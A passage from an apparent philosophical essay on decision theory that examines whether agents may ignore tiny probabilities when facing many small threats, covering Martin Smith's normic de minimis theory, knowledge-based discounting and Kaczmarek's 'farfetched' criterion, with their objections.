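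*how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends a compromise between paying and always refusing: accept unfair demands some of the time, but too rarely for the other side to profit. It illustrates this with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Suppose $5 each would be fair and the proposer offers only $4. The other player should accept with probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so he would have done better to make a fair offer.

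The same method does little against many small threats. If a threat costs 0.01 units to make and the threatener demands 0.5 units, the agent can pay at most 2% of the time without making threats profitable. With 1,000 threateners, it would pay about 20 of them and leave almost all the risk in place. If bluffing costs nothing, the agent can't pay anyone without making bluffs profitable.

### Sincere threats and risks that are not threats

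If threateners are sincere and nothing deters them, an agent that always refuses suffers the same harms as one that evaluates each threat separately. But the refusing agent may know exactly how large the total risk is and accept it because it expects its reputation to be worth more. That bet is reasonable if the agent will face many more people who do respond to incentives, but not if the harm is so severe that the agent won't survive to benefit from its reputation.

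A policy of refusing threats also doesn't apply to faulty valves or road crossings. One commenter on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* says a driver should swerve if a boulder is rolling towards the car, because refusing to swerve doesn't make boulders less likely to roll towards cars. Another mentions a lender who will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. This isn't a threat in the relevant sense, because the lender would be acting in its own interest and not just to influence the owner. An agent that refuses all threats must still decide whether to add up such risks.

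Threats can be hard to distinguish from other risks. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) predicts that blackmailers would leave an artificial agent alone if they believed it would never pay, even when it found the threat credible. But the paper argues that such an agent would probably find blackmail hard to define. Somebody who refuses to accept less than $80 when splitting $100 seems close to a blackmailer, but somebody who insists on $50 seems reasonable. So does a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95.

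Threateners can take advantage of this uncertainty. If an agent ignores threats but takes precautions against natural hazards, such as a falling boulder, a threatener will want his threat to look like a hazard. One commenter says that threateners have an incentive to look like a boulder, and another suggests that they could send subordinates with no authority to negotiate. The post's defenders answer that the agent should still refuse if somebody created the boulder to influence it. This works when the agent can tell where the boulder came from, but an agent that faces thousands of far-fetched dangers will often have to guess.

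An easier approach is for the agent to add up all the threats against it, refuse every demand, and spend money on protection instead. Suppose a guard would stop half of the harms from 1,000 threateners for 300 units. If the agent considers each threat separately, the guard seems useless, because he removes only half of a one-in-a-million risk each time. If it pools them, hiring him saves about 500 units under either Naive or Tail Discounting, so the agent hires him and the threateners get nothing. Someone who only wanted the agent to waste its money could still send it empty threats, but people who make threats for profit would have no reason to send more.

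## Can "negligible" be defined so that small threats never add up?

Small threats add up because agents that discount them judge them by their probability, and probabilities add up. If something other than probability decided which threats were negligible, the agent might not have to work out which ones to combine. Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, proposes a definition of this kind. (He is a different philosopher from Nicholas Smith, who defended discounting in 2014.)

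### Two problems for probability thresholds

Smith begins with what he calls the disjunction problem. A disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B", and it is usually more probable than either of its parts. Suppose he wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls. Half of those have blue asbestos and half have brown, and the two kinds are equally harmful. If he ignores probabilities below 1 in 15,000, he may ignore each kind, since each has a probability of 1 in 20,000. But he may not ignore asbestos in general, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Whether he may drill therefore depends on whether he treats asbestos as one outcome or two.

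The machine with 200 possible injuries raised the same difficulty. Smith shows that always using the more detailed list makes things worse. Drilling also releases plaster, wood and concrete in slightly varying amounts, so a sufficiently detailed list has millions of outcomes, all below the threshold. An agent that ignores them all has nothing left to evaluate, and the formula for Naive Discounting divides zero by zero. The philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach suggested ignoring an outcome only if it is much less probable than some other outcome, which always leaves something to evaluate. But if the millions of outcomes are about equally probable, the agent ignores none of them and simply maximises expected utility.

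Tail Discounting avoids this difficulty for any one prospect, because it doesn't depend on how the agent lists the outcomes. It does not avoid Smith's other objection, the lottery problem. Smith would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, despite the small chance of killing somebody on the way. He would not get them by subjecting an innocent person to a "death lottery", in which the person dies if somebody draws the one marked ticket from a barrel. Adding blank tickets doesn't change his mind, even though enough of them would make the chance of a death lower than any threshold and lower than the chance of a death on the drive. If the lottery's painkillers are slightly cheaper, an agent with a probability threshold has to choose the lottery, and so does an agent that maximises expected utility.

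Smith's reaction to the death lottery may have little to do with risk, because whoever sets one up is arranging a possible killing, unlike a driver. A fairer test would compare two medicines that each kill one patient in a billion, one through a rare manufacturing fault and the other through a random process that works the same way in everybody. It is not obvious that a doctor should prefer the first.

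### What would need a special explanation

An agent with a probability threshold uses probability both to decide which possibilities to leave out and to weight the rest. Smith uses probability only for the weighting and uses abnormality to decide what to leave out. A possibility is abnormal, in his sense, if it would call for a special explanation given the agent's evidence.

An abnormal event needs a special explanation, but a rare event may not. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes longer, there must be some explanation, such as a breakdown or roadworks. If a poker player with three of a kind loses to a better hand, that is just bad luck. A death on the way to the pharmacy is like the late bus, because the brakes must have failed or someone must have run into the road. Drawing the marked ticket is like losing the poker hand, because that ticket could come up just as easily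 as any other.

To make this exact, Smith gives each possibility X a degree of abnormality, ab(X). This is a whole number from 0 upwards, or infinity if X is impossible. Degree 0 means that X needs no special explanation. Two of his rules matter here:

ab(A or B) = the smaller of ab(A) and ab(B)

ab(B given A) = ab(A and B) − ab(A)

The first rule holds because explaining either A or B also explains why "A or B" is true. So "A or B" needs only as much explanation as the easier of the two. The second rule measures how much more explanation B needs once A is given.

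The agent chooses a cut-off k and is allowed, but not required, to ignore any possibility whose degree of abnormality is above k. It then scales up the remaining probabilities and maximises expected utility as usual. Smith calls this normic de minimis expected utility theory, where "normic" is his word for risk measured by abnormality.

It follows that ignorable threats never add up. Suppose that the threats T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ all have degrees above k. The degree of "T₁ or T₂" is the smaller of their two degrees, so it is also above k. The same reasoning applies when we add T₃, and so on up to Tₙ. The possibility that at least one threat is real therefore has a degree above k, and the agent may ignore it, however large n is. Likewise, if Smith ignores each colour of asbestos, Smith must also ignore asbestos as a whole.

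The way the agent lists outcomes can still make some difference. If brown asbestos would be normal in a house like Smith's and blue asbestos abnormal, listing them separately lets him ignore the blue. But Smith proves that listing outcomes in more detail always stops making a difference eventually, once no outcome on the list has parts with different degrees.

The first rule also determines whether the agent can ignore the marked ticket in the death lottery. Some ticket must come up, so "ticket 1 or ticket 2 or … or ticket n" has degree 0, which means at least one ticket has degree 0. If all tickets are equally normal, they all have degree 0, including the marked one, so the agent can't ignore it even if there are a trillion blanks.

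### Two crowds

In Smith's example, a stranger demands his wallet and claims to have the authority to order a nuclear strike. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that this is true and that the stranger means it, and the war would kill several billion people, then refusing causes several deaths in expectation. Now suppose that a million strangers say the same thing and, unrealistically, that their claims are independent. The chance that at least one threat is real is about 1 in 1,000, ten times Buffon's threshold. But if any one of the threats were real, that would need a great deal of explanation, since people who command nuclear weapons don't normally rob strangers or start a war when someone refuses. If every threat has a degree above k, the agent may ignore all of them.

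However, abnormality depends on evidence, and a million people telling the same story is itself evidence. If the agent had reason to think that an army had mutinied, it would have to reassign the degrees of abnormality. The result holds only if the crowd itself doesn't make any of the claims easier to explain.

In a second crowd, a million threateners have real bombs, and each rolls a fair million-sided die. Each will set off a bomb if the agent refuses to pay and one particular number comes up. No face of a die needs more explanation than another, so every threat has degree 0 and the agent has to count them all. It would have to count even a single threat of this kind made with a trillion-sided die, although that threat would be far less probable than the nuclear stranger's.

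Pascal's mugger can't exploit this by rolling a die himself. By the second rule, the degree of "he has magic powers and the die comes up badly" is the degree of his having magic powers plus 0, so it is still above k.

Threateners with real weapons can exploit a definition based on abnormality, especially if the victim thinks that no amount of some goods can make up for a death. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* extends his theory to people who would rather inflict any number of mild headaches than cause one death. Treating a death as infinitely bad would not work for them, because a doctor choosing between medicines with a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient would have to regard all three as equally bad. Smith instead measures value along more than one dimension and uses abnormality to decide which risks of death to count. People with these priorities can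 ignore the nuclear stranger, but not a gunman with a trillion-sided die, who could demand anything they rank below a life.

Smith's rule doesn't help with the St Petersburg game either. Fifty tails in a row need no more explanation than any other sequence of fifty flips, so the agent counts every possible prize, and the expected payout is infinite again. In Rethink Priorities' terms, the agent may round down low credences but not low objective chances, which Bernoulli wanted to neglect.

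### Abnormal threats in large numbers

Suppose a million people with unrelated grievances each write to the agent and threaten to blow up its house. They all seem to be harmless cranks. For any one of them to carry out the threat, something would have to have gone badly wrong, such as a theft of explosives that nobody noticed, so each threat is abnormal. Suppose also that each threat independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being real.

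| A million threateners | Chance that each threat is real | Chance that at least one is | Pooled evaluation with Buffon's threshold | Smith's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strangers | 1 in a billion | about 1 in 1,000 | Must count them | May ignore them |
| Bombers with dice | 1 in a million | about 63% | Must count them | Must count them |
| Letter writers | 1 in a million | about 63% | Must count them | May ignore them |

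The last two crowds are equally likely to cause an explosion, but the agent may ignore only the letter writers. With ten million letters, the chance of at least one explosion would be about 99.995%, and the agent could still ignore it.

Smith describes a similar case. After an earthquake, 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, which will collapse if any of them fails. Engineers have tested each support, so a failure would be improbable and abnormal. If each has a 3% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the roof has about a 46% chance of collapsing. But the collapse is as abnormal as the least abnormal of these failures, so someone deciding whether to live in the building might be allowed to ignore it. Smith notes that the agent could choose a stricter cut-off, but he admits that this looks ad hoc without an independent reason for it, and he leaves the problem open.

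He denies that the roof example supports probability thresholds, because for any threshold, one could divide the collapse into many detailed outcomes that each fall below it, and then ignore them all. For the same reason, he thinks it would not help to ignore only possibilities that are both improbable and abnormal.

This is right if the agent checks the probability of each outcome separately. But the agent could instead group together everything it proposes to ignore, meaning all the possibilities with degrees above k, and check whether the chance that any of them happens is below t. Dividing the outcomes more finely would not change the result. The agent would then have to count the roof and the letters, but it would also lose the advantage of Smith's definition, because abnormal threats could again add up to a probability too large to ignore.

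Suppose an agent can face any number of independent threats, each negligible but with a probability of at least some fixed p above zero. No definition of "negligible" can then let the agent ignore any number of these threats together without also letting it ignore a near-certain danger. As the number of threats grows, the probability that at least one is real approaches 1.

### Lundgren and Stefánsson's objections

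Lundgren and Stefánsson, whose dilemma for regulators came up earlier, have made three other objections to Smith's theory. Smith replies to each in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

The first objection is that ignoring small risks can violate dominance, the principle that an agent should not choose an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Suppose one option gives 1 unit in each of three states of the world, while a second gives 1 unit in the first two and −1 in the third. If the third state is abnormal enough to ignore, the agent is indifferent between the options. Smith points out that every theory on which agents may ignore small risks has this problem, and that a defender could accept it. He also offers a tie-breaking rule. If options tie for best after the agent has ignored the abnormal states, it should choose the one with the highest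 ordinary expected utility.

Tie-breaking is enough to prevent dominance violations here, because the agent ignores the same states whichever option it is considering. On the remaining states, a dominated option can't be better than the option that dominates it, and if the two are equal, the agent breaks the tie against the dominated one. Some other versions of probability discounting violate dominance in more complicated cases even with tie-breaking.

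An agent with this rule will press a free button that makes all the letter writers go away. If pressing the button costs a penny, there is no tie, and the agent may leave it alone. This leads to the second objection, that Smith's theory lets people ignore risks they could cheaply avoid. Lundgren and Stefánsson give medical examples, including diabetes and Addison's disease, which are physiologically abnormal but have effective treatments. Smith replies that a diagnosis always starts from evidence, and that a disease may be quite normal given the patient's symptoms.

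Smith imagines booking a trip abroad when it occurs to him that he might have early Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection that can have no symptoms at first. He has no rash or fever, and as far as he knows, no tick has bitten him. He thinks he is entitled to ignore the possibility. Finding a tick bite would change this, because the disease would then need less explanation. So would a rash, because it would need another explanation if he did not have the disease.

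This seems right for booking a trip but less so if somebody offers him a cheap and reliable test for a disease. Suppose he has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having the disease, leaving it untreated would cost him 1,000,000 units, and the test costs 1 unit. The test saves him 10 units on average. The theory allows him to maximise ordinary expected utility and take it, but also allows him to refuse, and it would still allow this if he faced a thousand such diseases.

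The third objection is that the most severe possibilities are sometimes the most abnormal. Lundgren and Stefánsson give the example of radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release, usually in minute amounts. They argue that very high levels are abnormal but far too dangerous to ignore. Smith replies that a high level in one sample doesn't need a special explanation just because the average level is known to be low. It would need one if somebody had tested that sample and found it safe.

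Smith accepts that an agent may sometimes ignore an extreme harm, and he thinks this is correct. He takes an example from the philosopher Dylan Balfour, in which a shopper is choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one of them passes some diplomatic buildings, so there is a slightly higher chance of hitting an envoy's car, wrecking urgent negotiations and starting a nuclear war. If the shopper counted this risk, it could outweigh the prices and the length of the drive. Smith thinks the shopper may ignore the risk, and few people would disagree.

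If statistics alone can't make a possibility abnormal, as his reply about radon implies, it is hard to see how they could make one normal. For example, the mugger might try to prove his magic powers by guessing numbers between 1 and 1,000. If the agent starts with a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ that the powers are real, six correct guesses raise it to about 99%. But a lucky guess needs no special explanation, for the same reason that the marked ticket needs none. Six lucky guesses therefore also have degree 0, so by the second rule they don't make magic any less abnormal. The agent is allowed to keep ignoring powers that the mugger almost certainly has. Smith might reply that six correct guesses do call for an explanation, and most people would agree. But on his account, no outcome of a lottery with equally likely outcomes calls for an explanation, and six lucky guesses are one of 10¹⁸ such outcomes.

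### Ignoring what one knows to be false

Kosonen discusses another alternative, Knowledge-Based Discounting, in which the agent takes everything it knows for granted and then maximises expected utility. If the agent knows that the mugger will not keep his promise, it ignores the promise, however much he offers.

Small threats can't add up under this rule either. If the agent knows of each letter writer that the threat is empty, taking all these facts for granted means assuming that nobody will blow up the house. So the rule has the same trouble with large crowds as Smith's.

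Under this proposal, how the agent treats the dice depends on whether people can know that a lottery ticket will lose, which philosophers dispute. If they can't, the agent has to take the bombers with dice into account, as it does under Smith's rule. If they can, the agent may know of most of the dice that each will come up safely, and it will then ignore most of a real danger. The result is even odder if exactly one of a million strangers has a bomb. The agent can't know that the bomber is harmless, because nobody can know something false. But if it knows that each of the others is harmless, then what it takes for granted implies who the bomber is.

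Kosonen objects that the rule exposes the agent to a money pump. Ticket A pays a great prize for guessing all seven numbers in a lottery. Ticket B pays a modest prize for guessing at least five. Suppose the agent knows that A will lose but doesn't know that B will. The agent holds B, and a seller says he will offer to exchange it for A if the agent gets at least five numbers right.

If that happened, the agent would accept the exchange, because A would need only two more correct numbers and the agent would no longer know that it was a losing ticket. But for now the agent knows that A is worthless, so it doesn't want to end up with it. It therefore pays the seller to withdraw the later offer, although it could have kept B for free by turning the offer down.

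The problem arises whenever an agent knows something, could lose that knowledge by learning something new, and doesn't know that this won't happen. Kosonen notes that the KK principle, which says that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, may avoid this problem. If the principle holds, the agent can't know that A will lose while being unsure whether it is about to lose that knowledge. Either it doesn't know that A will lose, in which case A is worth something, or it knows that B will lose too. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Kosonen (2025) still lists Knowledge-Based Discounting among the alternatives to fanaticism, but warns that they face serious problems, including money pumps.

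Smith's rule has a similar weakness if k is above 0. In an invented example, k is 1 and a threat depends on two surprising facts, that the stranger is a military commander and that he is unhinged enough to start a war over money. If each fact adds 1 to the degree of abnormality, the whole threat has degree 2 and the agent ignores it. But the possibility that he will prove he is a commander has only degree 1, so the agent has to count it. Once he has proved it, the threat's degree falls to 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent has to count the threat too. If it would then pay a great deal, it will pay something now to stop him from proving he is a commander. It then pays because of a threat it is ignoring, as in the example of the threat that arrives in steps.

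This can't happen if k is 0. Any evidence the agent thinks it might receive then has degree 0, and subtracting 0 leaves the threat as abnormal as before. But an agent with k = 0 may ignore everything that would need a special explanation, including late buses and burst pipes.

### Farfetched threats

Kaczmarek also starts from the idea that some possibilities are too farfetched to matter, but he measures how farfetched a possibility is by how badly it fits the agent's picture of the world. He first proposes that an agent may ignore a possibility if accepting it would require a large enough change to that picture, especially to its laws of nature. He calls the size of this change the possibility's distance. An agent that is unsure which picture is right could average the distances, weighted by its credence in each picture.

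Kaczmarek rejects this version because of cases like one in which the agent has three models of the world and may ignore anything with an average distance above 100.

| Model | Credence | Distance of event 1 | Distance of event 2 | Distance of event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Second | 49% | 200 | 100 | 1 |
| Third | 2% | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Average | | about 102 | about 98 | about 102 |

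The agent may ignore events 1 and 3, and so treat event 2 as certain, even though it has only 2% credence in the one model where event 2 is at all close. Kaczmarek therefore uses the earlier definition of an outlandish event, which depends on how much credence the agent gives to the models in which the event happens.

This definition handles the case of the letter writers better. Stolen explosives and unnoticed breakdowns happen in the world as the agent believes it to be, so the agent has to count these threats and the failing supports, though it may still ignore a million magicians.

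The drawback is that the agent is allowed to ignore much less. The nuclear stranger's story is odd, but it breaks no law of nature, and some people do command nuclear weapons. An agent that puts the chance at one in a billion apparently has to count it, and should then hand over its wallet. Kaczmarek doesn't claim that his principle prevents all exploitation, and he mentions that the warlord who promises medicine if it snows might be lying. He argues that it prevents a threatener from making up for an implausible story by raising the stakes without limit, because at some point the harm becomes more than anyone could bring about in the world as the agent understands it.

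Kaczmarek's definition keeps outlandish threats from adding up to a serious risk only because it limits the total credence in all outlandish models. That limit is itself a probability threshold, applied to the total. An agent that judged the models one at a time could dismiss a thousand of them, each with a credence of 1 in 20,000, and would then ignore a 5% chance that one of them was true.
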